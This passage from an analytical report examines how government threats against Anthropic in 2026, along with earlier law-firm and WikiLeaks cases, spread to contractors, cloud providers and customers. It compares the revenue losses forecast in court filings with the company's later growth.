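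The larger harm may be the cases that firms no longer take. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) cites the legal writer David Lat, who found that big firms were mostly missing from lawsuits against the administration's policies. If firms that never made a deal are also staying away, the pressure has spread well beyond its targets. That would be over-compliance, because no settlement or order forbids those firms from suing the government. But firms may also avoid such cases because their corporate clients dislike that kind of work.

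Settling could also lose a firm clients. In a shareholder lawsuit in April 2025, Microsoft, a large federal contractor, replaced Simpson Thacher, which had settled, with Jenner & Block, which was suing the administration. Microsoft gave no public reason. Settling also created a political risk, because companies expect Democrats in Congress to investigate firms that made deals, according to Law360's *Trump Ties, Firm Deals Likely Focus Of Congressional Probes*. Even so, Lat thought the firms that settled had not fared too badly.

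### The firms that sued

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey each sued within five days of the order against it. All four won in district court between 2 May and 27 June 2025, before judges appointed by presidents of both parties. Judge Howell relied partly on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *NRA v. Vullo*, which limits officials' power to punish speech through third parties. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the conservative Washington Legal Foundation, says the four injunctions kept the firms from losing security clearances, government contracts and access to federal buildings.

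These victories suggest that Karp was too pessimistic about what would happen to a firm that fought. But Paul Weiss may have been more exposed, because much of its income came from mergers and other corporate deals, in which clients often need approval from federal regulators. Susman Godfrey does only litigation, and its clients may value a firm that is willing to fight. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since WilmerHale has a large practice before federal agencies and still sued.

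On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals defending the orders. It changed its mind the next day, and the court allowed it to continue. The Miami Herald reports that at the hearing on 14 May, the department's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that the First Amendment does not protect a law firm's commercial associations, including whom it hires. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* describes his other main argument, that the Constitution lets the president decide who holds a security clearance.

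The government's best argument is probably the one about clearances, because courts have long been reluctant to second-guess such decisions. Judge Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee, asked whether precedent allowed the court to resolve that part of the dispute at all. But a president could have full control over clearances without having the power to make a manufacturer report its patent lawyers. If the government won only on clearances, the contractor rule might therefore stay blocked.

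After the hearing, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a decision within weeks. ABA Journal's 20 November report on the settlements mentioned no decision, but it covered the orders only briefly. A separate challenge by the American Bar Association, the country's main lawyers' organization, was still under way in August, when the Justice Department again asked the judge to disqualify Susman Godfrey from representing the association.

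### How well the theory fits

If partners leave because they fear losing government business, those that do a lot of it should leave most often. Perkins Coie's account of its clients fits this, but Best Buy sells mainly to households, and a small company like Tableau probably had little federal business to lose in 2010. Such companies may have feared bad publicity or a hostile senator more than a lost contract. In Kreimer's Pennsylvania example, the attorney general also used a press release to punish an internet provider. L, the loss a partner fears, should therefore include harm to its reputation as well as lost government business.

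The prediction about substitutes fits these cases better. Best Buy could fill the shelf space with other antivirus programs, and Amazon lost only one small customer. A company in the middle of a lawsuit pays much more to replace its lawyers, because the new ones have to learn the case. The company can more easily send its next case to another law firm, and its current firm may never find out why.

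The exits also came in bursts. WikiLeaks lost its host and its main payment channels within about a week, and five law firms settled on the same day. The threshold model predicts this, but companies that react separately to the same news will also move at the same time. Amazon's exit may have made PayPal's easier, or both companies may have been reacting to public anger over the cables.

WikiLeaks' experience contradicts the prediction that exits slow or fade when officials go quiet. In January 2011 the US Treasury said it had no grounds to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, yet the card companies stayed away for years. A payment company had little to gain from taking back one small customer, and it would have had to explain the decision publicly.

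The theory of the target's own decision explains these cases better. WikiLeaks exists to publish secrets, so complying would have meant abandoning its purpose, and it kept operating after losing most of its income. The firms that settled paid a small part of their revenue and kept the right to refuse work. In both cases, the choice seems to have depended as much on what the target was asked to give up as on how many partners it could lose.

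### Threats that leave little record

These three cases cannot show how often such threats work. Each became well known partly because partners left. If a senator asks a company to drop a customer and the company ignores the request, there may be no lawsuit, no lost revenue and nothing for a journalist to report.

Suppose officials make 100 threats and partners leave in 20 cases. If the press reports 18 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, a researcher who relies on the press will find that 18 of 22 threats worked, or 82%, when the true rate is 20%.

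Secrecy can also hide successful threats. An official might call a contractor, which then lets a subscription lapse without the supplier ever learning about the call. Kirkland disclosed the value of its work for the government more than a year and a half after its deal, and only after lawmakers had repeatedly asked. The known cases could therefore give too high or too low a success rate, depending on whether failed threats or quiet successes are more common.

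One way to reduce the problem is to start with a complete list of the organizations that officials threatened. The law firm case comes close to providing two such lists. Trump signed orders with these penalties against five firms. Four sued and one settled. In March 2025, the employment commission also publicly sent letters about diversity programs to 20 firms. Six of them settled. Two others sued after Trump signed orders against them, and the remaining 12 did neither.

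Those 12 firms are easy to miss in news coverage of the settlements and lawsuits. They may have ignored the threat, or quietly changed their diversity programs and stopped taking cases against the government. Their clients' decisions are even harder to trace, since a company does not have to announce that it has sent its next case to another firm.

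## How the threat against Anthropic spread to contractors and customers in 2026

Most threats against a company's partners leave little trace, but Anthropic's lawsuit made emails, internal memos and sworn statements public within weeks. These records make it possible to compare the partners' actions with their legal obligations on the day they acted, which matters because those obligations changed several times in three weeks.

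| Date (2026, Eastern time) | Event | Legal force for private firms |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | The press reports that Hegseth is close to designating Anthropic a supply chain risk | None |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" | None; he warns Anthropic alone |
| 25 February | The Pentagon asks Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they rely on Claude | None; it only requests information |
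| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Directly, none; the order is to agencies |
| 27 February, 5:14 p.m. | Hegseth tells the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic | No statute authorizes it |
| 4 March, 8:48 p.m. | Anthropic receives two letters dated 3 March | Formal designations that cover certain Pentagon purchases |
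| 5 March | A Pentagon memo tells officials to write a ban into defense contracts | Binds a contractor once its contract contains the ban |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts | No change until a court rules |

### Warnings before any order

The first public threat appeared in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, which quoted a senior Pentagon official promising to "make sure they pay a price". The official said that after a designation, anyone who wanted to do business with the US military would have to cut ties with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), an official also threatened to make all Pentagon vendors and contractors certify that they used no Anthropic models.

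Neither supply chain statute allows a ban that wide, but Hegseth repeated this broad version in his post, and at least one law firm later passed it on to clients.

Anthropic's finances may explain why the official talked about other companies. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Axios put Anthropic's annual revenue at $14 billion, so losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue. But Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest US companies used Claude, and Axios wrote that some of the military's suppliers almost certainly did too.

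At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened both a designation that would have forced contractors to remove Claude from certain military systems and an order under the Defense Production Act that would have kept it there without Anthropic's limits. These threats seem to contradict each other. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed in the summary judgment order that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it".

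The Pentagon could answer that both measures had the same purpose of stopping a supplier from limiting military operations. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting, but an official can admire a product and still not want to depend on the company that makes it. For contractors, however, the two threats led to opposite plans, and they had three days to guess which threat he would carry out.

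The next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess how much they relied on Claude, and it planned to contact all the major contractors that supply fighter jets and weapons systems. Lockheed confirmed the request and said it came ahead of "a potential supply chain risk declaration".

An agency that might soon exclude a supplier has good reason to ask how much disruption this would cause, and the Pentagon's request did not require either company to stop using Claude. But both companies depend heavily on the Pentagon, and they learned from the request that officials were interested in their software. That could raise p, a firm's estimate of its chance of punishment, before anyone had issued an order. The request also resembles Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect", because the Pentagon was using a few large firms to find out who dealt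 with its target.

Boeing's defense division had no active contracts with Anthropic. An executive told Axios that Boeing had once sought a partnership but found Anthropic "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry". Someone later counting defense firms without Claude could therefore have mistaken Boeing for a company that had stopped using it.

### Two posts in one afternoon

More than an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired, Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

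Hegseth's post came 13 minutes after the deadline. Anthropic pointed out in its complaint that he did not define "partner" or "commercial activity." Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Nvidia does business with the military, so the post, taken literally, would have forced it to stop selling Anthropic the chips that Anthropic needs to survive.

A contractor's lawyers might well have concluded that Hegseth could not mean this, but they still had to guess what he meant. They had no earlier case to rely on. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* (2026), a summary of the California lawsuit.

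The same day, Anthropic gave customers its own interpretation in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It said a designation could affect contractors only in their work for the Pentagon, and that access for individuals and ordinary commercial customers was "completely unaffected". The government's lawyers later accepted much the same limits. At the time, however, Anthropic had an interest in keeping its customers' business and could not promise how officials would treat them.

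The government retreated most clearly at the hearing on 24 March, when its lawyer conceded that Hegseth's instruction had no legal effect. According to the preliminary injunction order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the lawyer also said the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors over commercial ties to Anthropic that were separate from their military work. The order records that the lawyer answered "I don't know" when Lin asked why Hegseth had published the instruction.

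The concession left some risk. The government refused to agree to a court order against enforcing the instruction, because the Pentagon was still assessing the situation and "will take action as needed". Contractors could now be fairly sure that they were allowed to keep Claude, but less sure that keeping it was safe. The concession also came 25 days after the post, when many firms had already made their plans.

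The government later argued that only the formal designation, not the post, had legal consequences. If that is right, contractors had no duty to leave Anthropic during the five days between the post and the letters. Lin disagreed and called the post a "secondary boycott", a boycott aimed at firms that deal with the real target. But the government did not defend the instruction as lawful, so on either view the firms that left in those five days did so without a valid order.

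### The letters and the contract ban

Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, sent Anthropic revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation that evening.

Michael had also written the memo that justified the designation, so poor coordination between officials is an unlikely explanation. He may have hoped that a deal would make the designation unnecessary, and he may also have been using it to get better terms. Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the memo, which described Anthropic as a hostile company that posed an unacceptable risk.

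The letter under section 3252 was much narrower than the post, applying only to purchases for national security systems. It did not mention the post, so Hegseth neither repeated nor withdrew the wider ban.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) used the letter to reassure customers on 5 March. He wrote that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them, and that even military contractors could keep using Claude for anything unrelated to their Pentagon contracts. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked message to his staff and offered to supply the military at nominal cost during the transition.

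On the same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer sent the memo about writing a ban into all defense contracts. The memo gave contractors a much better reason to remove Claude from military work than the post had, because a firm cannot safely ignore a term in its own contract the way it can ignore a post with no legal basis.

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review orders under section 4713. Anthropic challenged everything else in California. Filing the suits did not suspend the measures it challenged, so partners had to make their decisions without a ruling until Lin issued her injunction on 26 March.

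### Agencies that obeyed the president

Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day. The General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the government, removed Anthropic's models from its AI platform and ended an agreement that offered Claude to all three branches. A State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub[contractor]".

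More agencies followed over the next few days, according to Lin's order. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize Claude. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. A few of the agencies that Anthropic sued had taken no relevant action, perhaps because they had never used Claude.

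Anthropic lost these agencies as customers, but they were not over-complying in the ordinary sense, because the president is their superior and had told them to stop. Lin later held that most of them had acted unlawfully, but few civil servants would have refused a presidential order because of a legal theory that no court had yet accepted. Some agencies may have left faster than they had to, because Trump did not say which ones qualified for the six-month phase-out.

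The Pentagon itself was slower to drop Claude. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in its campaign in Iran. Claude was part of Maven, a system that identifies and prioritises targets. Replacing a model inside a working targeting system takes much more effort than blocking a chatbot on office computers, so the delay fits the theory that organisations take longer to leave a supplier when its product is harder to replace.

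Some agencies passed the order on to the organizations they paid. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which a private company runs for the Energy Department, told Anthropic that it was shutting Claude down. If the laboratory was following that instruction, this was ordinary compliance with a paying customer.

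### Contractors that expected a ban

Defense contractors had to act on less certain instructions. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that some were already cutting ties with Anthropic. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the direction of the president and the Pentagon.

On 3 March, before the letters arrived, lawyers specializing in government contracts and technology predicted that contractors would remove Claude even though the ban might fail in court, according to Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026). They saw this as a sign of how quickly firms adapt to the administration's preferences when competing for government money. Their view closely matches the theory, in which the law matters to a partner only because it changes the chance of punishment.

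The most specific report concerns ten companies backed by J2 Ventures, which invests in defense startups. According to McNamee, J2's managing partner, Alexander Harstrick, told CNBC that the ten had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it. Harstrick said most of the firm's companies had large defense contracts and were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements". He spoke within a week of the posts, when contractors had seen few formal requirements.

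The startups were complying in anticipation when they removed Claude from their military products at the start of March. They guessed fairly well, since the Pentagon did designate Anthropic and did decide to put a ban in its contracts. McNamee also reports that a number of defense technology companies had told their employees to stop using Claude. If those instructions covered civilian work, they went beyond both statutes.

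Public statements by contractors may exaggerate how much they changed. Lockheed had good reason to announce that it would follow the Pentagon, whatever its engineers did. Harstrick was speaking for unnamed companies that need to stay on good terms with the military. Because reporters called defense firms first, the news coverage is not evidence that these firms left more often than others.

In client alerts that Anthropic gave the court, major law firms advised contractors to audit "their Anthropic exposure now" and prepare to use alternatives. This was prudent advice for a company with Claude inside a weapons system, but the alerts probably also reached companies that used Claude only to summarize meetings.

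Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a bulletin from an American law firm, shows how legal advice can widen a threat. Taft told clients that because of the supply chain label, any company that wanted Pentagon business had to stop dealing with Anthropic. This was Hegseth's version, which neither statute supports. The bulletin mentioned Anthropic's narrower reading, but said it was unclear how agencies would interpret the label.

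Taft's advice was more limited than its description of the ban. It suggested that clients find out where they used Claude, including inside other companies' software, and replace it in their work for federal agencies, but it did not tell them to give up Claude in commercial work. It also warned that a contractor that had used Claude to prepare a proposal or build software for the Pentagon might have to disclose that use or undo it to avoid signing an inaccurate certificate. A firm that cannot trace every use of Claude may find it safest to remove it everywhere.

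Taft updated the bulletin on 27 March, the day after Lin's injunction and three days after the government's concession, but mentioned neither. A client who read it that day would have thought the ban was stronger than the government's own lawyer did. Taft ended the bulletin by offering to help clients plan the switch. The advice may have been honest, but this is the situation that worried Langevoort and Rasmussen, in which lawyers earn more from a risk that looks serious but manageable.

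### The partner with a contract at the FDA

An Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a rival model to do work for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is not part of the Pentagon. Section 3252 gives the defense secretary no power over the FDA's purchases, and Hegseth's section 4713 letter concerned the Pentagon's own purchases. This exit is harder to classify than the others, but on the statutes alone, the partner over-complied.

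But the partner had a different reason to expect a ban. Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, had announced that it was disabling Claude. An agency that uses a contractor's product built on Claude is arguably using Claude, so the partner could reasonably expect the FDA to object. It therefore belongs with the contractors that anticipated a rule. If it had also dropped Claude from its work for private hospitals, that would have been over-compliance.

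Over-compliance is more usefully judged by what a careful lawyer could have concluded at the time than by hindsight. In early March, such a lawyer would probably have told the partner to switch. Lin later declared Trump's order unlawful, so in hindsight the partner gave up something the law had allowed all along. But by that standard, even a contractor that removed Claude after an agency formally told it to might count as over-complying.

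Anthropic had built custom applications for a second federal contractor, which indicated that it might suspend this work or even remove Claude from systems already in use. It is impossible to tell whether removing the applications would have been over-compliance. It would have been if they were for the contractor's private customers, but if they were for a federal agency, the contractor was in much the same position as the FDA partner.

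### The cloud companies that stayed

Anthropic's largest distributors kept selling Claude. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the designation allowed the company to keep Claude in its office software, GitHub programming service and AI platform for every customer except the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, which cites CNBC. Google and Amazon also kept Claude on their cloud platforms.

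Google interpreted the designation similarly to Microsoft. A spokesperson said that it "does not preclude us from working with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). In these statements, the three companies only told customers what they could still buy and did not defend Anthropic's red lines.

Amazon also helped carry out the ban where it thought the ban applied. Lamba (2026), in *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*, reported on 10 March that the company was helping customers move their Pentagon work to other models on its cloud. This made Amazon close to what Verdier calls a "sanctions optimizer", a firm that does what a rule requires and no more. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, so moving all Pentagon work went slightly beyond what it required.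 But the section 4713 designation reached further, and Amazon's customers could expect a wider ban in their contracts anyway.

All three companies do a great deal of business with the government, so they had much to lose if it punished them. The theory explains their decision by how much they would have lost by dropping Claude. This loss, V in the model, was high because they earn money each time a customer uses Claude through their platforms. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, which named both as affiliates when it filed its lawsuit. The model's p was probably low, because the Pentagon relies on all three companies' cloud services and would have struggled to punish them all at once.

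A small defense startup is in almost the opposite position. It may depend on one or two military contracts, and it can usually replace Claude with another model at modest cost. The pattern matches the prediction that the hubs that earn the most from a lab will stay while smaller firms leave. But three cloud companies and ten startups are too few to prove it, especially since they aren't a random sample.

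The formal letters probably made it easier for Google and Amazon to stay with Anthropic. The two companies made their statements on 6 March, two days after Anthropic received the letters, when their lawyers could interpret a specific document instead of a post. Their decision also mattered to other firms, because if Amazon had removed Claude from its cloud, thousands of businesses might have lost access without deciding to leave Anthropic.

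### Firms that no statute could reach

Over-compliance is clearest where neither statute could apply. A retailer that dropped Claude despite having no military business did more than even Hegseth's post required, unless he was using "partner" in a very unusual sense.

Some firms were unsure whether the ban covered them. A group of industrial trade associations told the court that their members did not know whether they could keep hosting Claude for "purely commercial customers with no defense connection", which both statutes allowed. The associations also asked whether the Pentagon would reject products already on sale that contained code written by Claude. That was harder to answer because it could depend on the product and the contract.

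Most of the evidence about what such firms did comes from Anthropic. Paul Smith, an Anthropic executive, said in a declaration that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted the company to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he also described customers ending contracts and negotiations, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars that had not closed on time.

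In its complaint, Anthropic wrote that dozens of companies had asked for clarity or guidance, and that some wanted to know their rights to terminate. A customer could ask these questions and keep using Claude, so the inquiries show that fear of the government spread widely, but not that many customers left. Delays also differ from cancellations, because Anthropic may still have signed a delayed contract a month later. Banks treated many charities similarly, delaying their payments far more often than closing their accounts.

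The court's summary also does not group the customers by their ties to the government. Some of those that ended contracts may have been defense firms that expected a ban. Others may have had no military contracts but sold to companies that did, and feared having to certify that they did not use Claude. Without a list of the customers and their government business, nobody can tell how many of those that left were plainly over-complying.

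Anthropic had an interest in making the harm look large. To win a preliminary injunction, it had to show that it was suffering damage a court could not easily repair later, and Smith's declaration was part of that argument. Smith could face serious consequences for making false statements to the court, and Lin treated much of his account as undisputed. But that means only that the government offered no evidence against it, and the Pentagon had no easy way to check what customers had told Anthropic in private.

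Some customers may also have used the dispute to bargain. For example, an insurer about to sign a three-year contract for Claude, but unhappy with the price, could mention the designation and ask for a discount or the right to cancel at any time. It would risk little by asking, and Anthropic's sales staff could not easily tell whether it was frightened or just negotiating. If the insurer would have delayed signing anyway to get a better price, the threat gave it an excuse for the delay but did not cause it.

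Other customers could have had a sensible business reason to hesitate. The president had threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences, and for a few days its chip suppliers and cloud hosts appeared to be under orders to stop doing business with it. A company choosing software to use for years might have worried that Anthropic would not survive. The threat would then have cost Anthropic a sale even if the customer had no fear for its own government business.

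## What the pressure cost Anthropic, against what was forecast

When Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the dispute could cost the company anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion that year, depending on how customers understood the threat.

### Rao's estimates

The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes much of Rao's declaration. On a narrow reading of the government's actions, customers would stop using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon, which put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. On the broadest reading, which Rao called "maximal", customers would believe they could lose their government contracts by doing any business with Anthropic. Rao thought defense contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon were the most likely to take this reading,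 and estimated that Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from them. After allowing for how likely each customer was to take the maximal reading, Rao put Anthropic's total possible loss at "multiple billions of dollars".

Anthropic's loss depends mostly on how customers interpret the law, and very little on what the law says. Suppose that customers with government contracts pay Anthropic $5 billion a year (an invented figure). If firms that account for 10% of that money read the statutes and designation letters as broadly as possible and leave, Anthropic loses $0.5 billion a year. If the share is 50%, it loses $2.5 billion a year under the same statutes and letters.

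Another law firm, like Taft, nudged customers toward the broader reading. Quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026), it told contractors to prepare for questions from customers on government contracts that the designation did not cover.

Rao also worried about investors. Anthropic had earned a little over $5 billion since it began selling products and had raised more than $60 billion in outside funding, so it could not pay for new models out of sales. Rao described a feedback loop in which investors avoid a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid a company that struggles to raise money. One major investor had told Rao that the Pentagon was contacting companies in its portfolio about their use of Claude.

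Rao's declaration, like Smith's, was meant to help Anthropic win an injunction. The specific losses that the company reported at the time were much smaller than the forecast. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the main ones:

- more than $100 million of expected business from the partner that dropped Claude for its FDA work
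- about $180 million in disrupted negotiations with financial institutions
- a paused contract worth $15 million
- a $5 million cut to another customer's contract

These add up to about $300 million, some of which Anthropic might still recover. They were examples from the first ten days, so the total was probably higher. But most of the "multiple billions" depended on decisions that customers had not yet made.

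### The Pentagon's leverage

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes that the $200 million in the Pentagon agreement was a ceiling. The agreement was therefore worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $14 billion in February 2026.

$100 million / $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

An investor quoted by Fortune (2026) expected little harm because the agreement was "really just one contract". The table compares that expectation with the larger losses that Anthropic's executives described.

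| Possible loss | Amount | Share of a $14 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million a year | 0.7% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | About 1% |
| All expected public-sector business in 2026 | Over $500 million a year | About 4% |
| "Multiple billions", taken as $2 billion | $2 billion in 2026 | 14% |

The shares are probably too high, since Anthropic was growing fast and could expect to earn far more than $14 billion in 2026. The ratio between the rows matters more. By frightening Anthropic's partners, the government could threaten it with a loss at least 20 times as large as losing a year of the Pentagon agreement. If a red line were worth $500 million a year to a lab, the lab would keep it if only the contract were at stake, but might give it up to avoid the loss in the last row.

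### Revenue and valuation through 2026

After the dispute, Anthropic's sales grew by much more than the loss Rao feared. Its revenue run rate passed $30 billion by April, according to DIGITIMES, and $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put it at more than four times February's figure. Actual revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to over $11.5 billion in the second.

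Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus for its initial public offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the period. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes Anthropic had issued, so the loss is not evidence of damage from the Pentagon.

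Investors also continued to fund Anthropic. In May, the company raised $65 billion, about as much as it had raised in total before the lawsuit, at a valuation of $965 billion. In November, it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). It took in about $91.6 billion before fees, calculated from the share counts it published with the price (Anthropic, 2026) and the extra shares it reported selling at the closing (Anthropic, 2026). Rao's feedback loop had not started, or at least had not lasted.

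The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity. On 28 February, the day after Hegseth's post, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to Lightsource. Free downloads earn nothing by themselves, and most of the money at stake came from businesses, but large businesses were not leaving in visible numbers. Several Fortune 500 companies said in mid-March that they were not changing their contracts, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026). Bret Greenstein, a consultant, attributed this to the difficulty of removing Claude from the software companies had built around it.

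### Government business and the prospectus

Government contracts made up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That share doesn't show how much government business Anthropic lost, because its other revenue had grown so much. At a run rate of $65 billion, 1% would be $650 million, more than the half billion dollars Anthropic had expected from the public sector before the dispute.

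Some of the loss was real. Another Fortune article (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Up to a third may still have relied on them more than three months after Hegseth's post.

Anthropic told investors that the wider risk remained. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. It said customers might delay buying Claude, decide against it or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company also warned that regulators might enforce rules against it that they did not enforce against similar rivals, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

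These warnings are weak evidence that customers were leaving. Shareholders can sue a company that fails to mention a risk, so prospectuses list almost everything that could go wrong. SpaceX had also warned in its prospectus about its relations with the government. Still, Anthropic had much less reason to exaggerate the harm now that it was trying to sell shares than it had in court.

### Why growth can hide a loss

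Anthropic could have grown this fast and still have lost billions of dollars in revenue because of the threat. If its revenue stayed at August's rate of $65 billion a year throughout the second half of 2026, its total for the year would be about $49 billion. If it would have earned another $2 billion without the threat, the loss would be only about 4% of what it could have earned. Nobody could detect a gap that small from the total, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute.

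The publicity makes the total even harder to interpret. An investor told Fortune that the dispute would be a "net positive", with "contracts lost but millions of supporters won". If new customers spent $3 billion because they admired Anthropic's stand, and frightened customers withheld $2 billion, revenue would rise by $1 billion even though the threat had worked on many partners. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) leaves open whether the commercial gain could make up for the lost government revenue over time.

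A shortage of computing power may also have limited Anthropic's losses. Particle News reported that demand for Claude was straining Anthropic's supply. A company that cannot serve everyone can give a departing customer's computing power to another customer, and so loses little revenue. A lab with spare capacity could not replace the revenue this way.

Events did not fully test Rao's forecast. Rao's gravest warning, that the harm would be "almost impossible to reverse", depended on the government's actions staying in force, but Judge Lin blocked many of them 17 days after Anthropic sued.

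### Customers with and without defense work

Comparing similar firms with and without defense work would be a better test. Suppose that 20% of firms in each group paid for Claude in February, and that by May the share had risen to 25% among defense contractors and 35% among the others. Claude would have gained customers in both groups, but if the contractors' share would otherwise also have reached 35%, the threat kept 10% of contractors from paying for Claude.

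The comparison needs data from earlier months to check that the two groups had been growing at the same rate.

The best public data on business customers come from Ramp, which helps firms manage their spending and can see which AI suppliers they pay. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that the share of its business customers paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March, the month of the designation. The gain broke a record set the month before. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share reached 34.4% in April, passing OpenAI's share, 32.3%, for the first time.

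Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". The data support that conclusion for businesses in general, because a mass move away from Claude would have been visible and wasn't. But Ramp divides firms by industry and source of funding, not by how much defense work they do. A small group of contractors that dropped Claude out of fear could easily go unnoticed among thousands of other firms.

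Ramp's measure also counts a firm as a customer regardless of how much it spends. A company that halved its spending on Claude, or stopped using it for military work but kept it for accounting, would still count.

ClearanceJobs, a job site for workers with security clearances, carried 88 advertisements that mentioned Anthropic or its products in the first quarter of 2026, almost as many as the 89 in all of 2025. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department* presents this as a sign that many defense contractors kept using Claude.

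The figures are weak evidence. The quarterly total combines March with two months that came before Hegseth's post. An employer might also want someone who knows Claude in order to replace it, and 61 of the 88 advertisements also mentioned OpenAI. Rao's estimate of a 50% to 100% loss among defense-dependent customers therefore remains untested.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a formal power to order Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers the same day.

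The order concerned cybersecurity, not the red lines. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Users could then have found unknown software flaws and written working code to exploit them. Hegseth used the occasion to repeat that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic, but the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that officials only wanted another way to punish Anthropic.

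American citizens also lost access, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice. Blocking by location would not have been enough, because the order included foreigners living in the United States. Websites in Pennsylvania were overblocked because of a similar difficulty with precise blocking. Cutting off Americans was over-compliance by Verdier's definition, since Anthropic gave up sales that the order allowed.

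The order affected every user of the two models within hours, and Anthropic's partners had no choice. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Hegseth's post was nominally broader, covering all commercial activity with Anthropic, but each partner decided how to respond, and the largest ones kept doing business with the company.

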